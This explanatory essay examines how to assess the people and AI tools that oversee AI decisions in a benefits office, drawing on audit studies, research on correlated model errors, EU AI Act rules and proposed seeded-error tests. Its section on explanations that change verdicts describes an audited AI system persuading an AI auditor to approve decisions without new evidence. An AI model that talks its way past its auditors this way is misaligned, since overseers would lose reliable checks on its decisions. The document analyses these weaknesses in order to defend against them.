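The detector might not work well either. It presumably flags reviewers who approve more than 95% of the system's outputs. If the system is right 98% of the time, the detector would flag a perfect reviewer, who approves 98% of outputs, but not a reviewer who approves 90% by rejecting every tenth output unread. An auditor could have found this problem by asking how often the system is wrong, but the problem doesn't appear in the appendix's entry.

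This example shows that a model can notice missing evidence, record that it is missing, and still give full marks. An office could guard against this with a rule in ordinary code that caps the grade at 3 until someone supplies the raw log. The example covers only one control in two invented organisations, so it can't show whether models generally overrate human oversight.

The audit tool has its own human oversight control, which requires a person to confirm every grade. To discourage automation bias, Bhaladhare made the grade buttons equal in size and included a note of what was missing, but the model's grade is already selected. The person running the audits changed two of the 90 grades, both because the model had received unreadable files. The assessors, who worked separately, differed from the model by more than half a point on 17 grades.

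Bhaladhare reads the two changes as strong agreement between the person and the tool. They also fit the pattern in the benefits office, where the review step is well designed and the reviewer approves nearly everything. The person may have had a good reason to leave the grades alone, because the experiment was meant to study the model's grades. But a company that used the tool this way could claim that a human had checked every finding, and its customers would learn very little from that claim.

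### Explanations that change the verdict

Auditors normally let an organisation respond before they settle a finding. This is fair, since the auditor may have overlooked a document or misread a policy, but it also gives the organisation a chance to persuade the auditor to change the finding. In Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rohit Krishnan tested whether one AI system could do this to another. He simulated 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses.

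In each case, an AI system made a decision supported by some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. A second model audited the decision and gave a first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the audited system could reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence.

In 12% of cases, the auditor first doubted the decision but then approved it, sometimes with caveats, after receiving an explanation but no new evidence. In one example, an AI model had passed its overall launch test but did worse at supporting small businesses. The policy required the company to disclose such a weakness or have an approved plan to address it. The auditor noticed that the evidence didn't settle whether the company had met this requirement. The audited system agreed, but argued that certification with a disclosure was reasonable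 and that later testing could address the remaining issues.

A benefits office could reply in the same way. If the auditor finds no sign that caseworkers ever override the system, the office might say that its staff are experienced, that overrides are naturally rare and that it will start monitoring them next quarter. All of this could be true, but the auditor would still have no evidence that the reviews work.

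When Krishnan also reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence, the rate fell from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures all involved the disclosure of weaknesses, especially when the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited system could see the auditor's full reasoning. The system could then aim its reply at the exact point the auditor was unsure about.

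When the audited system couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. This supports the idea that the replies caused the wrong approvals, but with so few cases, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none if the true rate were also 12%. Krishnan doesn't say how many cases were used to calculate the wrong-approval rates of 12% and 4%, so the size of the reminder's benefit is also uncertain. An office's manager might also be more or less persuasive than the AI system that wrote these replies.

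Even a low success rate per reply adds up over a whole audit. Suppose an office has ten controls that don't deserve approval and replies to all ten findings. If each reply succeeds 12% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. With a 4% success rate, the chance is about 34%. These errors all favour the office, because offices don't dispute good grades.

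Krishnan suggests a stricter rule. If the auditor objected that the organisation hadn't shown something, the verdict can change to "compliant" only if the organisation supplies evidence of it, or the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and explains why. He worries that this would be too rigid, since a good argument can change what existing evidence means without adding to it. That worry is reasonable for borderline questions of policy, but it matters less when the question is whether reviewers ever override the system, because the office can produce the log.

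### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Krishnan compares his simulation to an experiment on human auditors that provides much stronger evidence about a related problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants for two years.

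The audit system was itself a well-designed control that didn't operate in practice. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for false reports. But when an independent agency measured pollution at the same places soon after the auditors, it found that 29% of the ordinary audits had falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention.

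Duflo and colleagues infer from the prices that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The plants were buying a report of compliance. The regulator didn't trust the audits and gave them little more than a formal review.

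For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. The independent agency rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more.

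Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement within these firms, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

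The company that sells a language model's audits has income to protect, even though the model doesn't. If offices choose their own AI auditor, a vendor whose tool often rates offices as ready will keep customers more easily. Offices can also shop around more cheaply than the plants could. Suppose an office that isn't ready has a 10% chance of passing any one tool's audit. If the tools make their mistakes independently, an office that tries five of them has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and it can show the regulator only the pass. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the tool or by requiring offices to declare every audit they run.

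The price of a proper audit also matters when a language model does the auditing. A model can read an office's policies for almost nothing, but someone still has to recheck decisions and watch how people work, which costs about as much as before. An audit that saves money by skipping this work has the same weakness as the cheap audits in Gujarat, even if everyone involved is honest.

The comparison is limited because oversight is harder to recheck than pollution. A second team can measure pollution again a few days later, but an expert rechecking oversight first has to work out which of the system's recommendations were wrong.

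### Evidence that costs nothing to write

Documents are also becoming weaker evidence because AI can write them. In 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance, of generating fake compliance reports, according to MIT's newspaper The Tech (2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a further allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. The reports covered SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used information security standards.

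These remain allegations. Inc. reports that Delve has disputed them and attributes the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it, according to *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a TechCrunch article reposted by Observatorio Global. The split doesn't prove the accusations. The case concerns who produced the evidence and who signed it off, so it doesn't show how accurately a language model grades genuine documents.

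The risk exists whether or not Delve did anything wrong. An office that has never reviewed a refusal could ask a chatbot to write a review policy, minutes of a meeting about it, and a year of plausible log entries. If these files were consistent with each other, an auditor who saw nothing else, whether AI or human, would have little basis for doubting them.

One possible defence is to add information from outside the organisation. *A Multi-Agent Framework for AI Readiness Assessement with Adaptive Surveys* (Jonak and Wodecki, 2026) proposes AI agents that would interview an organisation's staff and compare their answers with public sources such as news and company reports. The system would measure readiness to adopt AI rather than readiness to oversee it. It has no results yet, but a trial is planned in two or three organisations, which experts would also assess by hand. Public sources might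 reveal a scandal or a lawsuit over wrongful refusals, but they would rarely show how a benefits office works day to day.

The office's own case system is a better source, as long as the auditor takes records from it directly instead of accepting the office's selection. Ordinary code could draw 50 approved refusals at random, and someone who knows the benefit rules could recheck them without seeing the caseworker's decision. If four of the 50 turn out to be wrong, the true share of approved refusals that are wrong is probably between 2% and 19%. Even the low end of that wide range would mean that about one approved refusal in 50 is a mistake, which the auditor could not have learned from a policy document. A language model could summarise each file and find the relevant rule, while the expert decides whether the refusal was right.

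## When AI examines the people who oversee AI

The benefits office could end up with one language model recommending refusals and another scoring the caseworkers who check them. The objection that this is circular combines three separate problems. The assessor may make the same mistakes as the model it helps oversee, and then it can't recognise a caseworker who catches them. The company that sells the assessor may earn more when the assessor finds offices ready. The assessor can also go wrong, so somebody competent has to oversee it, and the office then has to find out whether that person is competent.

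Each problem can occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy. A charity with nothing to sell could still build an assessor that shares every blind spot of the benefits system. A vendor could bias the results of an assessor that doesn't share the system's mistakes.

### When the caseworker is right and the assessor is wrong

Suppose the system recommends refusing an applicant because it has misread the rule on income from lodgers, and the caseworker objects. The assessor has no answer key, so it works out for itself whether the refusal was correct. If the assessor misreads the rule in the same way, it will mark her objection as a mistake.

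How often this happens depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the system and the assessor each err on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors correlate at 0.6, both err on 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 13.6%. For 1,000 recommendations, the numbers are:

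| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 736 |
| Only the system wrong | 160 | 64 |
| Only the assessor wrong | 160 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 136 |

The system makes 200 mistakes in either case. If a caseworker objects to all 200, an assessor whose errors are independent of the system's wrongly marks her down for 40 of those objections. If the assessor's errors are correlated with the system's, it wrongly marks her down for 136, about two thirds of the 200.

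The effect on rankings is worse, because correlated errors lead the assessor to rate a colleague who approves everything without checking above this caseworker, who never makes a mistake. Because she is always right, the assessor gives her a mark whenever it is right itself, which is 800 times out of 1,000 in both columns. It gives her colleague a mark whenever it agrees with the system, which happens 680 times with independent errors but 872 times with correlated errors.

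This reversal occurs whenever the assessor shares more than half of the system's mistakes. If both have error rates of 20%, the correlation between their errors needs to exceed only 0.375 for this to happen. More accurate models wouldn't necessarily prevent it. If both erred on 2% of cases and the correlation stayed at 0.6, the assessor would still share about 61% of the system's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the assessing model works out the right answer itself. If a marking guide already states that the payslip covers two weeks, the model only has to check whether the caseworker said so. But the same problem arises if a model wrote the guide.

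### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement reveals little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how accurate the models are:

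CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of approve-or-refuse cases. The correlated pair in the table agrees on 87.2%, so its CAPA is (0.872 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.6, the same as the correlation. CAPA is more useful when a question has more than two possible answers, because it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability each model gives each option. Two models that favour opposite options by 51 to 49 nearly agree, although their final answers differ.

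Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions. Without an answer key, the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, like the assessor in the lodger case. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%. This bias goes beyond the preference for AI-written answers seen in hiring, because a judge can favour a similar model from another company.

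The judges were marking other models, and nobody has shown that they would favour a person in the same way. It seems plausible, though, that an assessor similar to the system would mark a caseworker's answers as right because she has worked with the system for years and picked up its habits.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Some of it could still come from faulty answer keys, because when a key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and the benchmark will record a shared mistake.

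Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

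The 60% figure can't be used in the joint-error formula, which requires the rate at which both models are wrong. The figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In an approve-or-refuse decision, they always do, because there is only one wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to assessing people. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. But they calculated each error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. If the human misjudged a CV, both models would appear wrong in the same direction, so the true correlation is probably lower.

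In the result most relevant to the caseworker, one model's answers served as the answer key for other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. An expert caseworker would likewise be underrated by an assessor that knows the benefit rules less well than she does.

### Using a different vendor's model

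Tests published in 2026, some on newer models, suggest that buying the assessor from a different company is a weaker precaution than one would hope.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If the system and the assessor each erred on 20% of cases, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would reduce their shared errors from 12.4% to 11.3% of cases. All four correlations exceed 0.375, the level above which the caseworker who approves everything comes out ahead at those error rates.

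Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when they tested whether pairs of models accepted the same false claims. They used 15 models with publicly available weights and applied a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to read its verdict. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

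The formula explains why, since part of the overlap comes from the correlation and the rest from the error rates themselves. Choosing a different vendor doesn't in itself lower the error rates, and can even raise them. Suppose the office's current assessor errs on 20% of cases, and its errors correlate with the system's at 0.6. The office replaces it with one that errs on 30% of cases and correlates at 0.4. The shared errors hardly change, going from 13.6% to 13.3% of cases, while the new assessor makes many more mistakes that the system doesn't share.

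Individual pairs varied far more than these averages. Across pairs and datasets, both models accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims. An office would therefore learn more by testing both models on a few hundred cases with known answers than by comparing their makers.

Another precaution is to have a panel of models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For the right answer, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

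9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same average correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong about a caseworker's objection, so an expert should read the file before the caseworker loses marks for objecting.

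Even in a very large panel, every model can fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few of the problems may have had faulty answer keys. Voting cannot produce the right answer to problems like these, because none of the models has it.

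*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when forecasting 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons. However, these figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have a large error in the same direction, even if neither missed anything. Casework differs from forecasting in this respect, because a caseworker's files usually contain an answer that somebody could have found.

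### Who gains from a finding of "ready"

Suppose the company that sells the benefits system also sells the assessor. Since offices are supposed to have competent overseers, every "not ready" result could delay a sale or force the customer to pay for training. A company that sells oversight courses has the opposite incentive, because it earns more when people fail. These are arguments from incentives, and there seems to be no research on whether commercial readiness assessments lean in either direction.

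The company could end up with a lenient assessment without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose its developers try five sets of scoring instructions whose results agree equally well with expert markers, but which pass anywhere from 55% to 75% of caseworkers. The most generous set will bring the fewest complaints from customers, which gives the company a reason to choose it.

Environmental audits in Gujarat improved after researchers stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. That change would not be enough here, because the AI assessor's maker may profit from the result no matter who picks the assessor. It would help more if someone with no stake in the sale set the pass mark and chose the cases.

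If the office has an outside record of who catches errors, it can tell a generous assessor from one that shares blind spots with the model being overseen. A generous assessor passes too many people who miss errors but rarely fails anyone who catches them. An assessor with shared blind spots also fails people who were right, especially those who object to mistakes that both models make.

The office may also struggle to get details about the tool it has bought. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's provider must legally show that the tool complies with the AI Act, but the model's maker only has to give the provider fairly high-level information. More detailed documentation goes to the authorities. Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of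 the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, wrote 488 questions for providers to work through. A provider that uses a closed model may be unable to answer some of them.

An assessor for overseers would pose the same difficulty. Its vendor may not know why the underlying model scores an answer as it does, and an update to that model could change the scores. Two products from unrelated vendors could also run on the same model. An office that wants its assessor to be independent of its benefits system should therefore ask both vendors to disclose which model they use and report any change.

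### The assessor as a high-risk system

*Annex III* of the AI Act lists as high-risk AI intended to evaluate job candidates or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. It also lists AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, which could cover the final exam of an oversight course at a vocational college. According to *Recital 57*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, employment uses are included because these systems can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers.

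Whether the assessor counts as high-risk depends more on how the office uses the score than on how the model works. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a system that scores applicants' written or oral answers to decide who gets an interview is high-risk. A system that marks quizzes in voluntary training isn't, as long as it only gives feedback to the employee and plays no part in appraisals, promotions or managers' decisions. The same assessor, with the same questions, therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules if only the caseworker sees the result and uses it to decide what to study, but probably falls within them if her manager uses it to decide whether she can refuse claims without a second signature.

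Having the manager make the final decision wouldn't change this. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission asks whether the AI meaningfully shapes access to a role, for example by producing suitability scores, even if a person decides. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow tasks, such as sorting the information in CVs into a database. But it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Scoring a named caseworker's readiness looks very much like profiling.

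A model that audits only the office's policies doesn't evaluate any individual, so the employment rules probably don't cover it. They could apply if the model also read the override log and ranked the caseworkers.

Once the high-risk rules apply, an office that uses a high-risk assessor will have duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's text, the office must tell the caseworkers and their representatives before it starts using the assessor, and keep the assessor's logs for at least six months. It will also need staff who are competent to oversee the assessor, in addition to the AI system that the assessor was bought to test them on.

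### Where the regress can stop

Article 26 doesn't require an office to use AI to test competence. If an office does use AI to test the people who oversee its AI assessor, that test might need overseers too, and in principle this could repeat forever. The chain ends if people establish the competence of the assessor's overseers in some other way.

Having experts test the reviewers by hand is also affordable, because each level of oversight needs fewer people than the one below. An office with 400 caseworkers might need eight people to review the assessor's scores. Testing all 400 caseworkers by hand could cost too much, but experts could spend a full day with each of the eight reviewers.

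Unlike the caseworkers, those eight have to notice when a score is wrong. A caseworker who is excellent at spotting wrongful refusals may not know whether a transcript deserves a two or a four. The eight are also open to automation bias, as the person who ran Bhaladhare's audits may have been. If they see only the transcript and the model's explanation, they will find it hard to catch a mistake that sounds reasonable, so they also need to know what some of the caseworkers actually caught.

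### Checks from outside the loop

Circularity would make the assessment invalid if models supplied the recommendations, the cases, the right answers and the marks. It is a much smaller problem when something outside the models determines which recommendations were wrong. Suppose an appeals tribunal has overturned 30 of the office's refusals, and the caseworkers review those files, mixed with sound ones, without knowing the outcome. If a caseworker objects to 25 of the 30, she is right 25 times, whatever the assessor thinks of her reasons. The next section describes how to build such a test.

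The source of the errors in the test matters as much as the answer key. If a language model invents them, it will tend to choose errors that language models can recognise, so the test may leave out the ones that the system and the assessor share. Refusals overturned on appeal avoid this problem, but they leave out wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. In the models' yes-or-no answers, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. An office could ask its assessor on separate occasions whether a refusal was correct and whether it was wrong. But the check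 will miss the error if two models consistently misread the lodger rule, because they will reject the true claim and accept the false one.

Human assessors, the obvious alternative, have blind spots too. If a supervisor taught the whole office to misread the lodger rule, she will approve of caseworkers who misread it. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters preferred candidates whose skills resembled their own. People also make correlated mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the sentence questions were worth about four to six independent votes, compared with a little over two for the nine models. The estimate for people is probably too high, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

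Human assessors can have blind spots and still be useful, as long as those blind spots differ from the system's. Suppose a supervisor errs on 25% of cases, compared with 20% for the AI assessor, but her errors correlate with the system's at only 0.2. She then shares about 42% of the system's mistakes, while the AI assessor shares 68%. She would mark the perfect caseworker right on 75% of cases and the one who approves everything right on 72%. The margin is narrow, but she would rank the two correctly, which the more accurate AI assessor failed to do.

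The supervisor is most likely to err by missing a mistake that the caseworker also missed, and the AI assessor by rejecting a correct objection. An office that uses both could send every case they disagree on to someone who knows the benefit rules and hasn't seen either mark. It should also send some of the cases they agree on, because the supervisor and the model may both have misread the lodger rule.

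## Testing an AI assessment against oversight with known answers

There seems to be no published study in which a language model interviews overseers before researchers count the AI errors those overseers catch. Such a study would not be especially hard to run. A benefits agency with several offices already has most of what it would need, including past refusals that a tribunal has overturned.

### The missing study

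The agency would need about 200 caseworkers, including some trainees, because a group of uniformly good overseers would make any interview look useless. Before starting, it would fix the interview questions, the scoring instructions and the version of the model, so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. Each caseworker would then do four things:

1. State how long she has worked on benefits and how long she has used the AI system.
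2. Take a short test, with right and wrong answers, on the benefit rules and the system's weak spots.
3. Take the interview, which the language model conducts and scores.
4. Process a large batch of files at her normal pace, with the system's recommendations attached and seeded errors in some of them, much as Dissanayake and colleagues had programmers check an agent's code.

The interview may make caseworkers more alert to mistakes, so half of them should process the files first, and everyone should wait several weeks between the two tasks. Whoever marks the files shouldn't know the interview scores.

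The agency would then fit two regressions. The first uses experience and the knowledge test to predict the share of errors caught, and the second adds the interview score. If the first explains 20% of the variation and the second 21%, the interview adds almost nothing. It could still correlate well with the catch rate on its own, because people who know the rules probably interview better, but a ten-minute quiz would have identified them more easily. With 200 people, the agency would have about an 80% chance of detecting the interview's contribution if it explains 4% of the variation left over by the other two measures.

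### Who decides which answers are right

The examining model may share blind spots with the benefits system, so it shouldn't write the answer key, even if it is good at finding errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems combined found 93. The other seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

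If the best system had written the answer key for a test based on those papers, it would have treated 29 errors as sound text. A reader who found all 100 errors would have scored 71 catches and 29 false alarms. The key might also have listed errors that weren't there, since Litvak didn't measure false positives. Pooling several models would help, but omissions matter a great deal in casework, where a refusal may be wrong because nobody asked for a payslip.

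A safer method is to start with files that experts have already settled and change one thing in each. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes such a test, which uses short drafts about company finances. Some drafts contain one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period, another company's number or a number with two digits swapped. The correct figures come from the companies' official filings, so nobody has to judge which figure is right. In a benefits file, the agency could substitute last year's income limit or another applicant's rent. Experts should still check each altered file, because some changes won't affect the decision.

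The AI model reviewing the accounts in that test caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line, and all of them when it could look up nine. People's catch rates probably also depend on how much checking a test allows. If caseworkers get ten minutes per file in the test but three at work, their results will overstate the share of errors they catch at work.

### Detection, false alarms and intervention

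The agency should separately score the share of seeded errors a caseworker flags, the share of sound recommendations she flags by mistake, and the share of flagged errors she then handles correctly.

The third can differ sharply from the first. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings were planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%). An expert whose own rating was already right had nothing to revise, so this doesn't prove that the experts failed to act. Still, a caseworker could similarly flag a refusal as odd and then let it go out.

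Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The separate scores let the agency check for synergy. If the two caseworkers who each caught eight of ten mistakes in 200 recommendations also corrected all eight, the one who wrongly overrode four sound recommendations leaves six wrong decisions, fewer than the ten the system would have made alone. The one who wrongly overrode sixty leaves 62, so the office would do better using the system alone. To compare these results with how each caseworker does alone, the agency would have both process a batch with the system switched off, which would also show whether they could take over in an outage.

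### How many seeded errors are enough

A short test gives a very rough estimate of any one person's catch rate. If a caseworker truly catches 80% of errors, the standard error of her result on ten seeded errors is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10) = 0.126

or about 13 percentage points. She could easily catch six one week and ten the next without having changed at all. The table shows what this does to a pass mark of 70%.

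| Seeded errors | Standard error at a true rate of 80% | Chance that someone who catches 80% fails | Chance that someone who catches 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 9 points | 9% | 6% |
| 40 | 6 points | 4% | 1% |

The study can use fewer errors per person than a decision about an individual would require. Suppose true catch rates average 80% and have a standard deviation of 15 points. A count based on ten errors then has a reliability of about 0.6, which weakens the observed correlation with the interview but leaves it detectable if enough people take part. Ten errors would be far too few for deciding who may refuse claims without a second signature.

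Forty errors are difficult to fit into a realistic test. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the test needs 2,000 files. Raising the error rate to 10% cuts this to 400 files, but then people see errors five times as often as they do at work, which keeps them looking for more.

The agency could instead spread the errors over a year of ordinary work. At five minutes each, 40 extra files would take a caseworker three hours and 20 minutes. The agency would have to invent the applicants and block any letters or payments, so that no real person suffered from a planted refusal. It would also have to wait a year for the results.

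### What the interview adds to a work test

Even an interview with some validity can pass many unsuitable people. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates for oversight jobs, 400 are competent. An interview that passes 80% of the competent candidates and 40% of the others would pass 320 competent people and 240 unsuitable ones. A seeded-error test that passes 85% of the competent candidates and 10% of the others would pass 340 competent people and 60 unsuitable ones.

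| | Competent people who pass | Others who pass | Share of those passing who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 320 | 240 | 57% |
| Seeded-error test only | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| Both | 272 | 24 | 92% |

The rise from 57% to 92% assumes that the two tests err independently, so that an unsuitable person who passes the interview is no more likely than other unsuitable people to pass the work test. This assumption could fail if the same model marked written explanations in both tests and gave fluent ones higher marks. If all 60 unsuitable people who can pass the work test also pass the interview, the 92% falls to 272 ÷ 332, or 82%, which is slightly worse than using the work test alone.

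The interview mainly saves money. Only 560 people take the seeded-error test, so if the test takes half a day, the employer pays for 280 days of testing instead of 500. But the number of competent people who fail at some stage rises from 60 to 128. An employer could reduce the effect of this by letting anyone who fails the interview ask for the test anyway, or by using the interview only to decide who needs which training.

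### Scenarios, simulations and logs

Some existing assessments are closer to the job than an interview about it. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) tested people in a US Navy robotics training programme. Their job simulation was a multiple-choice test built around naval scenarios. In one question, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, and engineers' reports say only "mechanical issue". Participants have to choose how this affects the model.

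Scores on these questions correlated at 0.61 with how well participants selected and labelled images to train an object detector, compared with 0.43 for a general AI literacy test. For written explanations of their choices, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.24. The general test correlated more strongly with performance on a third task, collecting a set of images (0.51 against 0.39). These differences are suggestive at best, because only ten people completed every measure. The true correlation behind the 0.61 could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.9. Bogart and colleagues also can't tell whether the scenarios helped because they were naval or because they required people to apply what they knew. None of the tasks measured how many of an AI system's mistakes people caught.

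*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Vantage, which replaces the questions with a simulated group project. A person works on a task with AI teammates, while a single model writes all the teammates' lines and steers the conversation to bring out the skill being tested. For instance, it can start a conflict and keep it going until the person has shown how they handle it. An oversight version could have a teammate put a wrong figure in the plan to see whether the person objects.

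*Towards developing future-ready skills with generative AI* (Elidan and Haramaty, 2026) reports on 373 conversations from 188 people aged 18 to 25. Steered teammates produced more evidence of the target skill than unsteered ones did, whereas telling people to pay attention to the skill made no significant difference. A scoring model agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The paper describes this as scoring on par with human experts, which is fair, but the experts' own agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.45 to 0.64).

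Globerson and colleagues acknowledged that outside measures of performance, such as managers' reports, may be the most compelling evidence of validity. They considered these largely impractical to collect, so they told a model to act like a person at a given skill level and checked whether Vantage's score matched that level. This was an easy test because, as in the simulated job interviews, the model playing the person used the same rubric as the scorer. For critical thinking, the skill closest to oversight, they had no human ratings yet and reported only results from simulated conversations.

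Logs of ordinary work avoid the artificial setting. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Claude classified 9,830 conversations from one week in January by whether users showed each of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts or questioning the model's reasoning. When Claude produced an output such as a document or code, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. This fits the worry that people scrutinise finished-looking work less. However, Anthropic notes that users may have tested the results elsewhere or checked them in their heads.

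The index covers only 11 of the 24 behaviours in its framework, because the rest happen outside the chat. It describes conversations, not individual users, and Anthropic didn't check whether people who showed more of the behaviours caught more mistakes. A benefits office could log whether a caseworker opened the payslip before approving a refusal, but it would still need seeded errors to find out whether she understood it.

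### A battery in which strengths can't offset failures

Verí proposes combining four layers of tests. The first is an objective knowledge test, such as a 12-question version of AICOS. The second covers how people verify claims, using a questionnaire and preferably a short verification task. In the third, people work on a realistic problem, then complete a questionnaire that assesses whether they relied on the AI reflectively, cautiously, thoughtlessly or collaboratively. The fourth is a practical challenge based on the person's job. For example, the person might learn halfway through that a plan rests on a false assumption, and the test would record whether they carry on, go back to an earlier version or ask for help.

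Under the proposed rules, a high score in one layer can't make up for failure in another. Someone who gives an AI agent permission to change files during a read-only task fails, however much she knows about AI.

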